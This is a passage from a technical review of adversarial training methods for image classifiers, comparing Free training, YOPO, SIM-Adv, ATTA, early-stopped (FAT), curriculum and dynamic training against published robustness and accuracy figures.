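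The perturbation from the last step on one batch carries over to the next, so the first update on each batch uses a perturbation made for different images. The model never trains on a batch with that batch's own last perturbation. With eight repeats, it trains on each batch once with the carried-over perturbation and then with the perturbations after steps one to seven.

Each step uses the full perturbation budget, so these iterates are not smaller perturbations. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, $\delta$ starts at 0 and every step adds or subtracts 8, so each value of $\delta$ is always −8, 0 or 8. If a pixel's perturbation starts a batch at 8 and its gradient stays negative, it reaches 0 after one step and −8 after two. If no gradient signs change, the perturbation reaches the corner that FGSM would choose within two steps, and the remaining six of the eight updates train on that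 same corner. Free training gets more varied examples only if the signs change, either because the loss surface is curved or because the weights have changed.

Training repeatedly on the same batch may make the network forget what it learned from earlier batches, which Shafahi and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. They tested this by repeating batches of clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell as the number of repeats $m$ rose, but with 16 repeats it was still above the 87.25% achieved by their model trained with seven-step PGD.

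YOPO, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, developed at about the same time, keeps the weights fixed while it attacks a batch. It saves computation by splitting the pixel gradient in two. Let $f_0$ be the network's first layer and $p$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Then

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x + \delta)$$

Computing $p$ takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other factor involves only one layer. YOPO-$m$-$n$ computes $p$ once, takes $n$ steps that recompute only the other factor, and repeats this $m$ times. It adds up the weight gradients at the $m$ perturbations, then updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 steps with about as much computation as five full forward and backward passes.

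If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, freezing $p$ makes all $n$ directions identical. Three steps of 2/255 then have the same effect as one step of 6/255, apart from clipping.

Zhang and colleagues describe Free training as essentially YOPO-$m$-1 with immediate weight updates. They prefer to delay the update because most training uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several versions of the same batch. Delaying the update also makes YOPO the closest of these methods to the average in the formula above, since all its perturbations attack the same weights.

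### One step per epoch

SIM-Adv, a method Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, spreads the attack across training epochs. In the first epoch, the attack moves each image one step of size $\varepsilon/n_1$ from its clean version, and the model trains on the result, which is saved. In the next epoch, the attack takes one more step from the saved image. After $n_2$ epochs, the attack starts again from the clean images. Each update takes two forward-backward passes, the same as single-step training.

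Between two steps on the same image, the model trains on the entire dataset, which takes about 390 weight updates for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that a gradient from the previous epoch is still mostly useful after these updates.

The researchers trained a model adversarially and also saved its versions from the three epochs before the final one. Adversarial examples made for these earlier versions worked almost as well on the final model, scoring above 0.93 on both measures of transfer, where 1 means no loss of strength. Examples from models trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well. The researchers then constructed an attack by taking one step against each successive version of the model. Ten such steps on CIFAR-10 raised the loss as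 much as an ordinary twelve-step attack on the final model, and forty steps on MNIST matched an ordinary thirty-five-step attack. After a full cycle, the accumulated perturbations are therefore about as strong as those an ordinary attack ends with.

Their training method, ATTA, uses this result by carrying each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, while keeping the perturbed image within ε of the clean one. On CIFAR-10, the one-step version uses steps of about half the budget and resets the perturbations every ten epochs, because those from early in training, when the weights change fast, are of little use later. For SIM-Adv on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also reset every ten epochs and used steps of exactly half the budget.

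One difference is that ATTA corrects for data augmentation. Image classifiers usually train on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image, so a saved perturbation no longer lines up with the image in the next epoch. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this problem. ATTA reverses the shift and flip before saving the perturbation. This correction raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 42.55% to 50.96%, though it lowered clean accuracy from 91.65% to 85.71%. Turning augmentation off gave only 82.53% clean accuracy and 41.64% under PGD.

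Carrying perturbations across epochs also takes memory. One perturbation for each CIFAR-10 training image comes to about 0.6 gigabytes in standard 32-bit numbers.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Step size | Weight updates between two steps on one image | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD training | 2/255 | none | 8 |
| Free | 8/255 | one | 1 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 2/255, in groups of three | none | about 5 |
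| SIM-Adv | 4/255 | a whole epoch | 2 |
| ATTA, one step | about 4/255 | a whole epoch | 2 |

### Over-perturbation

SIM-Adv is weakest at the start of each cycle, when the perturbations are small. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained this way was less robust to attacks than one trained on final iterates. They reduced the gap with *over-perturbation*, which makes the cycle length $n_2$ greater than the number of steps $n_1$ the attack needs to reach the edge of the budget.

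Their example is a 20-epoch training run with steps of a tenth of the budget. If $n_1 = n_2 = 10$, the perturbation can reach the full budget only in epochs 10 and 20, so the other 18 epochs use smaller perturbations. If $n_2 = 20$, it can reach the full budget in epoch 10 and stay there through epoch 20, for a total of 11 epochs.

| Setting | Epochs at full budget | Average maximum size, as a share of the budget |
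|---|---|---|
| $n_1 = 10$, $n_2 = 10$ | 2 of 20 | 55% |
| $n_1 = 10$, $n_2 = 20$ | 11 of 20 | 77.5% |
| $n_1 = 2$, $n_2 = 10$ | 18 of 20 | 95% |

The last row applies the same arithmetic to the setting that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset. They tried cycles from two to five times $n_1$ and reported the best result, which came from the longest cycle. In that setting, only one epoch in ten uses perturbations below full size, even though SIM-Adv began as a way of using intermediate iterates.

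As the name over-perturbation suggests, the printed update allows the perturbation to exceed the budget, because it clips each step but not the total, like the paper's BIM formula. After $n_2$ steps, a pixel could move by $n_2/n_1$ times the budget, a total of 40/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNIST. A change of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit into uniform grey, yet the model trained with this setting got 99.00% of clean digits right. The code therefore probably clips the total, but anyone who implements the method from the formula would need to add that clip.

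### Liu and colleagues' results

Liu and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of the method with steps of one tenth of the budget and a reset every 20 epochs. They said they were not suggesting that intermediate iterates should entirely replace final ones. All models in the table were trained on the same computer and converged after the same number of epochs.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST, 30-step BIM | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST, 10-step BIM | Fashion-MNIST, 30-step BIM | Seconds per epoch |
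|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.10% | 2.13% | 92.09% | 6.68% | 6.18% | 17.1 |
| One step per epoch | 99.08% | 94.04% | 89.19% | 70.74% | 66.03% | 18.7 |
| 10-step BIM | 98.97% | 93.24% | 88.59% | 67.45% | 65.96% | 56.5 |
| 30-step BIM | 99.06% | 93.51% | 86.52% | 71.12% | 70.75% | 142.4 |

The new method matched ten-step BIM training on both datasets while using about as much computation as FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST, it looked as good as thirty-step training when tested against a ten-step attack, but it was nearly five points less accurate against a thirty-step attack. Its accuracy dropped by 4.7 points between the two tests, while the model trained on thirty steps lost only 0.4 points.

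The 2020 evaluation added CIFAR-10, longer test attacks and a reimplementation of Free training. The BIM test attack ran for 40 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Free | 98.72% | 95.94% | 1.56% | 235 |
| | SIM-Adv | 99.00% | 96.57% | 92.55% | 293 |
| | BIM | 99.01% | 96.56% | 93.83% | 867 |
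| Fashion-MNIST | Free | 89.45% | 85.69% | 7.39% | 309 |
| | SIM-Adv | 88.96% | 79.78% | 65.93% | 391 |
| | BIM | 86.19% | 78.34% | 69.71% | 1,159 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free | 73.96% | 48.96% | 38.68% | 25,924 |
| | SIM-Adv | 77.21% | 54.12% | 43.69% | 26,692 |
| | BIM | 80.83% | 56.32% | 46.77% | 111,373 |

On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv, which trains on weaker examples, took 76% less time than BIM training, but its robust accuracy was 3.1 points lower and its clean accuracy 3.6 points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, its robust accuracy was 3.8 points lower, but its clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher.

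The fourfold speedup on CIFAR-10 is expected, since seven-step BIM training takes eight passes per update and SIM-Adv takes two. The threefold speedup on the other datasets is harder to explain, because the BIM models there trained on thirty-step attacks, which should have taken at least ten times as long as SIM-Adv. In the 2019 timings, ten-step BIM training took three times as long as the new method, and thirty-step training took nearly eight times as long. The 2020 times may therefore come from a shorter attack than the accuracies do, or from a setup where other work takes up most of the training time.

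Liu and colleagues attribute free training's collapse on the two greyscale datasets to its full-size steps, which reach only a few positions within the budget. The numbers also fit catastrophic overfitting, which long steps make more likely.

On CIFAR-10, Free training didn't collapse, but this version was much weaker than others. Shafahi and colleagues reported 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% under 20-step PGD with a large network. Wong and colleagues used a smaller network and got 78.38% clean accuracy and 46.18% under a stronger attack. The undefended network in Liu and colleagues' tests had 91.74% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for Shafahi and colleagues' undefended network, so some of the shortfall probably comes from the network. This table is still not enough to conclude that SIM-Adv beats Free training by five points.

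### Several changes at once

The comparison between SIM-Adv and BIM training can't show whether training on intermediate iterates helps, because the methods also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv takes steps of half the budget, while BIM training takes steps of a quarter of it. SIM-Adv also reuses old perturbations and computes one attack gradient per update, where BIM training computes seven. Any of these differences could account for the three-point gap, or some could help while others hurt.

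The most useful missing comparison is with single-step training from a random start, which also takes two passes per update. Liu and colleagues left out FGSM training, with or without randomness, because earlier studies had found that it failed against iterative attacks. Wong and colleagues had by then shown that a random start within the full budget could make it work. They also tried starting each FGSM step from the previous batch's perturbation, as Free training does. This gave 42.37% robust accuracy, only 1.6 points less than a random start. Any start away from the clean image seems to provide most of the benefit, at least when the carried perturbation comes from other images. The gain from ATTA's alignment correction suggests that an image's own earlier perturbation helps more.

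Liu and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best setting, which is fair to the competitors but tends to make all the scores slightly too high. A bigger concern is that they tested with 20 or 40 steps of BIM and PGD and did not use AutoAttack, which appeared that same year. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) shows that such attacks can rank other methods in the wrong order. They can also understate the gap between methods. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM's lead over Kim and colleagues' method grew from 1.4 points under 20-step PGD (53.1% against 51.7% accuracy) to more than 9 points under AutoAttack (47.8% against 38.3%). Without an AutoAttack result, SIM-Adv's three-point deficit could be larger or smaller than it looks.

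### Comparisons at equal computation

Shafahi and colleagues' own results strongly support Free training. On CIFAR-10, eight repeats gave slightly higher robust accuracy than seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time, though clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Increasing the number of repeats, $m$, from two to ten raised robust accuracy from 33.92% to 46.31% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 83.94%. On CIFAR-100, Free training with eight repeats did better than seven-step PGD training on both measures, with clean accuracy of 62.13% against 59.87% and robust accuracy of 25.88% against 22.76%.

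On ImageNet, however, Free training did worse than ordinary adversarial training. At a budget of 4/255, Free training with four repeats had 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under 100-step PGD. Ordinary training on the final iterate of a two-step attack reached 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues point out that Free training nearly closes this gap if it uses a ResNet-152 instead of a ResNet-50. The larger network takes 2.4 times as long to train, which cancels much of the time saved, and it is also slower to run once trained.

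The rival method used more computation in all these comparisons. It may have used more than it needed, because the PGD models had long training schedules. Wong and colleagues addressed this by giving each method a modern fast schedule, tuning its learning rate, and finding the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Weight updates, relative to PGD | Minutes |
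|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 80 | 1 | 17.49 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 80, counting repeats | 80 | 8 | 17.44 |
| Single step, random start | 15 | 30 | 1.5 | 6.34 |

Free and PGD training needed the same number of passes and almost the same time. Free training updated the weights eight times as often but gained nothing from it. Wong and colleagues explain that Free training benefits less from the fast schedule. With longer runs, PGD training reached 50.69% robust and 82.46% clean accuracy in 69 minutes, while Free training reached 46.18% and 78.38% in 21 minutes. The comparison at equal passes is the most direct evidence on whether training on every iterate uses a fixed amount of computation better, and on CIFAR-10 it doesn't seem to.

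YOPO's results are more favourable to every-step training. Zhang and colleagues compared YOPO with PGD training on a ResNet-18, using roughly the same amount of computation per epoch, and tested both with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 88.19% | 32.51% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.14% | 38.18% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 86.63% | 37.78% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 83.99% | 44.72% |
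| PGD, 10 steps | 84.82% | 41.61% |

YOPO-5-3 was 6.9 points more robust than five-step PGD training with the same compute, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. It was also more robust than ten-step training, with about half the compute. The added robustness may come from training on several perturbations, but YOPO also moves the perturbation further for each full pass, taking fifteen small steps to PGD's five. Training only on the last perturbation of the same attack would separate the two effects. YOPO also sums five weight gradients, which makes each update larger and acts like a higher learning rate.

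Later tests of YOPO models' robustness gave different results. Zheng and colleagues ran the original code on a larger network and got 48.24% accuracy under 20-step PGD, close to the published 47.98%. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), using figures from an earlier paper, reports only 34.2% for YOPO-5-3 under a stronger PGD attack and 32.8% under AutoAttack, with differences of several points between runs. In the same comparison, Free training has lower clean accuracy than YOPO-5-3 (76.6% against 82.4%) but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (41.0%). The network in this comparison was slightly smaller than Zheng and colleagues', but that can hardly explain a drop of 14 points.

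ATTA has the most impressive published numbers. Zheng and colleagues report 50.96% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 134 minutes of training with one step per epoch, compared with 47.07% after 2,027 minutes for ten-step PGD training. With ten steps per epoch, ATTA reached 54.33%, but this gain can't all come from the carried perturbations. Ten-step ATTA and ten-step PGD do the same amount of work per epoch, yet ATTA took 690 minutes and PGD took 2,027. The PGD model, which the researchers trained using its original implementation and recommended settings, evidently had a much longer schedule or slower code. Long adversarial training can lower robustness on test images, so the schedule may have reduced the baseline's accuracy.

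Two other results from the same paper suggest a smaller effect. When the researchers combined ATTA with TRADES, a training method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, ten-step ATTA reached 57.34% and ten-step PGD 56.6%. On MNIST, where the 40-step versions took similar amounts of time, ATTA had 97.28% robust accuracy and PGD 96.21%. Starting from an old perturbation seems to help a little when the number of steps is the same, and more when training uses only one step. On ImageNet at 2/255, two-step ATTA and Free training had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 43.5% and 43.4%, but Free training had 3.7 points more clean accuracy.

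### AutoAttack results and recent practice

Pan and Yao's benchmark compares more than twenty methods on the same network and 100-epoch schedule, with three runs each. It includes Free training but not SIM-Adv, ATTA or YOPO. The robust accuracies here are measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Seconds | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet robust | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
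| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 | 36.1% | 13.5% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 | 47.5% | 18.8% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 | 47.9% | 19.6% | 11,200 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 | 51.4% | 17.0% | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 | 48.1% | 19.8% | 28,573 |

It isn't clear which PGD row to compare Free training with. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging, which smooths the weights over recent updates, to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. If Free training used weight averaging, it should be compared with the last row, and on CIFAR-10 it is about 7 points less accurate than PGD on clean images and 6 points less accurate under attack. If it didn't, it should be compared with PGD without averaging, and it is equally robust but 10 points less accurate on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, Free training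 is worse than both versions of PGD on both measures.

N-FGSM is a better comparison for Free training because the two take the same time. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM was 3.4 points more accurate both on clean images and under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 11 points more accurate on clean images and 5 points more accurate under attack. A defender with this much computing time is therefore better off taking one step from a noisy start than repeating each batch.

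Carrying information from one epoch to the next has worked better than repeating batches. FGSM-PGI starts its single step from gradient information accumulated earlier in training. On both datasets, it came within 0.6 points of the best PGD model's robustness and took about 40% as long. It also uses explicit regularisation, so its robustness can't be attributed entirely to the starting point, and on Tiny ImageNet it needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 for N-FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* also builds on ATTA's carried perturbations. Its adaptive steps are sometimes too short to cross the budget in one epoch, but carrying the perturbation over lets them cross it in several. Both methods use old perturbations as a starting point for finding stronger examples, and neither relies on weaker examples being useful in themselves.

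Recent work aimed at maximum robustness still starts from the min-max objective. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps that objective but blends each epoch's weights with those of the previous epochs, to reduce swings in robustness during training and the decline that often comes late in a run. It also adds a penalty that brings the outputs for clean and attacked images closer together in relative size. Pan and Yao attribute much of the variation at the top of public leaderboards to larger networks, different training schedules and hundreds of millions of generated training images, so a high rank is weak evidence for any particular choice of iterate.

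Free training is still used where saving compute matters more than the last few points of robustness. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used it because it made it practical to adversarially train 36 network architectures on ImageNet. The paper studied whether attacks made on one robust model also fool others, so it needed many moderately robust models rather than one very robust model.

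## Training on one chosen step by stopping the attack early

A defender can also train on a single iterate per image, chosen by stopping the attack. In this *early-stopped training*, some images contribute an intermediate iterate and others the final one. The technique dates back at least to 2018, when the runner-up in a competition's defence track used it, according to Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed it into Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT) in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, and claim that FAT raises clean accuracy while keeping robustness competitive.

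### How FAT chooses a step

FAT runs PGD from the clean image for at most $K$ steps and checks the model's prediction before each one. Once the model is wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and stops, where τ is a small number that the defender sets. If the model is never wrong, FAT trains on the final iterate. If the model gets the clean image wrong and τ = 0, FAT trains on the clean image.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives a formula for the stopping step, which in this notation is

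$$t^* = \min\big\{\min\{t : F(x_t) \ne y\} + \tau,\; K\big\}$$

where $F(x_t)$ is the class that the model predicts at step $t$. The algorithm in the FAT paper differs slightly, because its countdown from τ runs only while the current iterate fools the model. If the attack leaves a weak region, the countdown pauses until the attack finds another. FAT therefore returns a misclassified iterate unless it runs out of steps, while the formula could return one that the model classifies correctly.

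For example, an image might first fool the model at step 3 of 10 and keep fooling it afterwards. The budget is 8/255 and the step size is about 1.8/255, as in the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments.

| τ | Iterate used for training | Largest possible change to a pixel | Attack gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | step 3 | 5.4/255 | 3 |
| 1 | step 4 | 7.1/255 | 4 |
| 3 | step 6 | 8/255 | 6 |
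| 10 (final-step training) | step 10 | 8/255 | 10 |

With τ = 0, the model trains on a perturbation of at most two-thirds of the budget. With τ = 3, the perturbation can already use the full budget, and FAT skips only the last four steps of refinement. If an image first fools the model at step 8 and τ = 3, the model trains on the final iterate, because the attack ends before it can take three more steps.

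Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of attack gradients per image rises during training, as the model becomes harder to fool, so stopping the attack early saves the most computation at the start of training. The saving also depends on whether the program drops finished images from the batch, since otherwise each batch takes as long as its slowest image.

### Why stop near the boundary

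The final iterate of a successful attack can lie deep inside the region the model assigns to another class. Training must then teach the model to give this point one label and the ordinary images around it another. Zhang and colleagues call this *cross-over mixture* and argue that it lowers clean accuracy. A point just past the boundary requires a smaller correction.

They illustrate the problem with a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, first on clean images and then with adversarial ones added. In a late layer, the outputs for the two classes overlap heavily under 20-step PGD but much less when each attack stops at its first success. This overlap is weak evidence that the labels conflict. If a model confidently mistakes a bird for a deer, its late layers will represent that bird much like a deer, and training can change that representation.

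The paper also has a theorem. Let $R$ be the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget fools the model. Then

$$R \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(x, y)\big]$$

If a misclassified point exists within the budget, $L^*$ is the smallest loss among such points plus a small margin. Otherwise, $L^*$ is the largest loss within the budget. The proof requires a loss of at least 1 at every misclassified point. The usual loss meets this condition when its logarithms are to base 2. Each breakable input then adds at least 1 to the second average, even at the misclassified point with the lowest loss. The second average is enough by itself because the budget includes the clean image.

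This bound is tighter than one that uses the maximum loss everywhere, but that doesn't make it a better training target. The error rate $R$ would be the tightest bound, but gradient descent can't use it. The theorem also assumes a perfect search, while PGD can miss misclassified points.

### Reported accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained large networks on CIFAR-10, starting with τ = 0 and raising it during training. They also added early stopping to TRADES and to MART, a method that gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong before any attack. All tests used a budget of about 8/255. "C&W" is a version of PGD that raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the correct class's score.

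| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-step PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES with FAT, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| TRADES with FAT, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
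| MART with FAT, 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| MART with FAT, 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At the same training budget, early stopping added about 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy and changed accuracy under PGD by less than one point. MART's accuracy under C&W fell more, by 1.4 points. Even 89.34% is well below the clean accuracy of an undefended network, so FAT recovers only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

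The more robust FAT models trained with twice the test budget. An image that first fools the model at step 6 of such an attack can enter training with a perturbation of 10.7/255, which is larger than any in the test. The gains therefore show that early stopping makes a larger training budget usable, not that weaker examples make a model more robust. In the paper's smaller experiments, models from ordinary PGD training became much less robust once the training budget passed about 15/255, while FAT models with τ = 0 or 1 remained robust under PGD. Accuracy under C&W still fell at the largest budgets for both methods.

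In a separate experiment with τ from 0 to 10, clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off around τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying values from 0 to 3.

The researchers took the figures for final-step PGD from earlier work instead of retraining the model, which weakens the comparison. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, can change robust accuracy by more than 7 points, so a fair test has to hold such settings fixed.

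### A retest with AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues ran that test on a ResNet-18. They kept the rest of the training recipe the same and raised τ by one at each of two chosen epochs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-step PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| FAT, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| FAT, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
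| FAT, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, more than Zhang and colleagues reported. Robustness fell by less than a point under PGD, which agrees with their results, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack drop seems to be more than noise, since six other small changes to the recipe, which gradually raised the learning rate or the budget at the start of training, moved the AutoAttack result by at most 0.4 points.

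So early stopping did not keep robustness in this test. PGD hid most of the loss.

### A better trade-off or a more robust model

A defender may still prefer FAT. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs a model receives are attacked, and that FAT gains $a$ points of clean accuracy and loses $b$ points of robust accuracy. Its overall accuracy is higher as long as

$$(1-q)\,a > q\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

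With the AutoAttack figures, the limit is 68%, 62% and 55% for the three schedules. FAT therefore makes fewer mistakes overall unless more than half of the inputs are adversarial. This calculation weights all mistakes equally, which would be wrong for a malware filter.

FAT seems to lose less robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained than TRADES or the single-step method of Kim and colleagues, although the networks and attacks differ. In TRADES, lowering the penalty weight β from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowers accuracy under 20-step PGD by 7.5, a loss of about two robust points per clean point. The method of Kim and colleagues has a similar ratio when compared with ten-step PGD training. In the retest by Pang and colleagues, FAT lost between 0.5 and 0.8 robust points per clean point.

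Pang and colleagues changed how the network normalises its internal values during the attack, using running averages instead of statistics from the current batch. Across six architectures, this raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Both accuracies rose on the ResNet-18.

### Adding steps as training proceeds

FAT's attacks lengthen automatically as the model improves. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a schedule that lengthens them for every image at once. Training starts with clean images, then moves to one-step attacks, two-step attacks and so on, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. The schedule adds a step when accuracy on held-out images, tested against all the attack lengths used so far, hasn't improved for ten epochs.

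Their $k$-step attack takes steps of $\varepsilon/k$, so even the one-step version can use the whole budget. The early examples are final iterates of short attacks, and their perturbations are less precisely aimed than the later ones but no smaller.

Cai and colleagues measured the share of images that the model still classified correctly under every attack they tried, including PGD with up to 100 steps. Their full method scored 69.27% on CIFAR-10 with a large network, compared with 46.18% for ordinary PGD training. It adds *batch mixing* to the curriculum, which fills each batch with examples from all the attack lengths used so far, and *quantization*, which rounds every pixel of a test image to one of 16 levels. They also tested how much each part contributes to the gain on a ResNet-50.

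| Training on CIFAR-10 | Without quantization | With quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Batch mixing | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without quantization, every version of the method was less robust than ordinary training. Curriculum and batch mixing together produced a model that withstood attacks of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images but had almost no robustness to the full set of attacks. This is evidence against the idea that mixing weak and strong examples protects a model broadly.

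The quantized results also need caution. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can easily break quantization used alone.

### Stopping when the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot. They measure instead how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the current gradient $g_t$ stayed constant:

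$$c(x_t) = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1 - (x_t - x)\cdot g_t$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, a budget of 8 brightness levels, gradient entries of 0.02 and −0.01 per level, and a current perturbation of +8 and −4. The first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.20, so $c = 0.04$. The attack could gain that much by moving the second pixel to −8, where $c$ would be zero.

Their *dynamic* training stops the attack on each image once $c$ falls to a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100 of 120, after which the attacks run to their ten-step limit unless they converge fully. (The printed algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round, but the comment beside it describes the rule correctly.)

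This rule can do the opposite of FAT. If the model is confidently right about an image, the gradient is usually small, so $c$ may be below the threshold before the first step. Dynamic training then hardly attacks the image, while FAT would run all ten steps on it. If an image fools the model early and has a large gradient, FAT stops the attack and dynamic training continues it.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a small eight-layer network and a large Wide ResNet, taking the final-step results for the large network from Mądry and colleagues. They describe the curriculum model's training only as gradually adding steps and don't mention quantization.

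| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Final-step PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Large | Final-step PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the small network, dynamic training improved clean accuracy and accuracy under both PGD and C&W. On the large one, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under C&W, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The curriculum's 23-point advantage in the original paper had disappeared.

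Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the loss is smooth and strongly concave within the budget, longer training brings the model closer to a stationary point of the min-max objective, but only to within an error proportional to the largest $c$ that the attack leaves. Their schedule drives this error towards zero. FAT has no such guarantee, because its attack can stop well short of the maximum even at the end of training.

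### Seeking the nearest boundary point

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposed max-margin training, which drops the fixed budget. The method is meant to increase each image's *margin*, the length of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, up to a chosen maximum.

The method first runs PGD with an initial budget. It then searches along the line from the clean image through the result, repeatedly halving an interval, until it finds the point where the correct class and its rivals are evenly matched. The model trains on that point. If the model already misclassifies the clean image, it trains on that image instead. If the margin exceeds the maximum, it skips the image. FAT, by contrast, can end a whole step or more past the boundary and never goes beyond its budget.

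Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the exact nearest boundary point increases the margin if the weight update is small enough. They also show that ordinary adversarial training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on an image's margin when the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when the budget is larger, which needn't move the boundary. Images that fool the model early in an attack have margins smaller than the budget, so this result is a better theoretical reason than FAT's theorem for training on versions of them nearer the boundary. In practice, however, PGD and a line search find only an approximate nearest point.

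In the original tests, models trained with the max-margin method were more robust than fixed-budget models on average over a range of perturbation sizes, and they matched models whose budgets the researchers had chosen carefully. Croce and Hein later tested the max-margin models with AutoAttack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the max-margin model kept 91.40% accuracy, compared with 88.50% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the max-margin model was less accurate than theirs, both under attack (41.44% against 44.04%) and on clean images (84.36% against 87.14%). Its accuracy had been 50.12% under an attack using the usual loss, so that attack would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

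*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) groups FAT and max-margin training as methods that stop the attack when the model misclassifies an image, and proposes stopping once the loss reaches a set threshold instead. A model may misclassify one image while still giving the correct label a probability of 45%, but misclassify another only once that probability has fallen to 20%. Stopping both attacks at the same loss would make the two examples about equally hard.

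### Weak attacks at the start of training

Dynamic training relies partly on Wang and colleagues' finding that the finished model was more robust when they replaced ten-step PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Gupta, Dube and Verma removed the early attacks altogether in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*.

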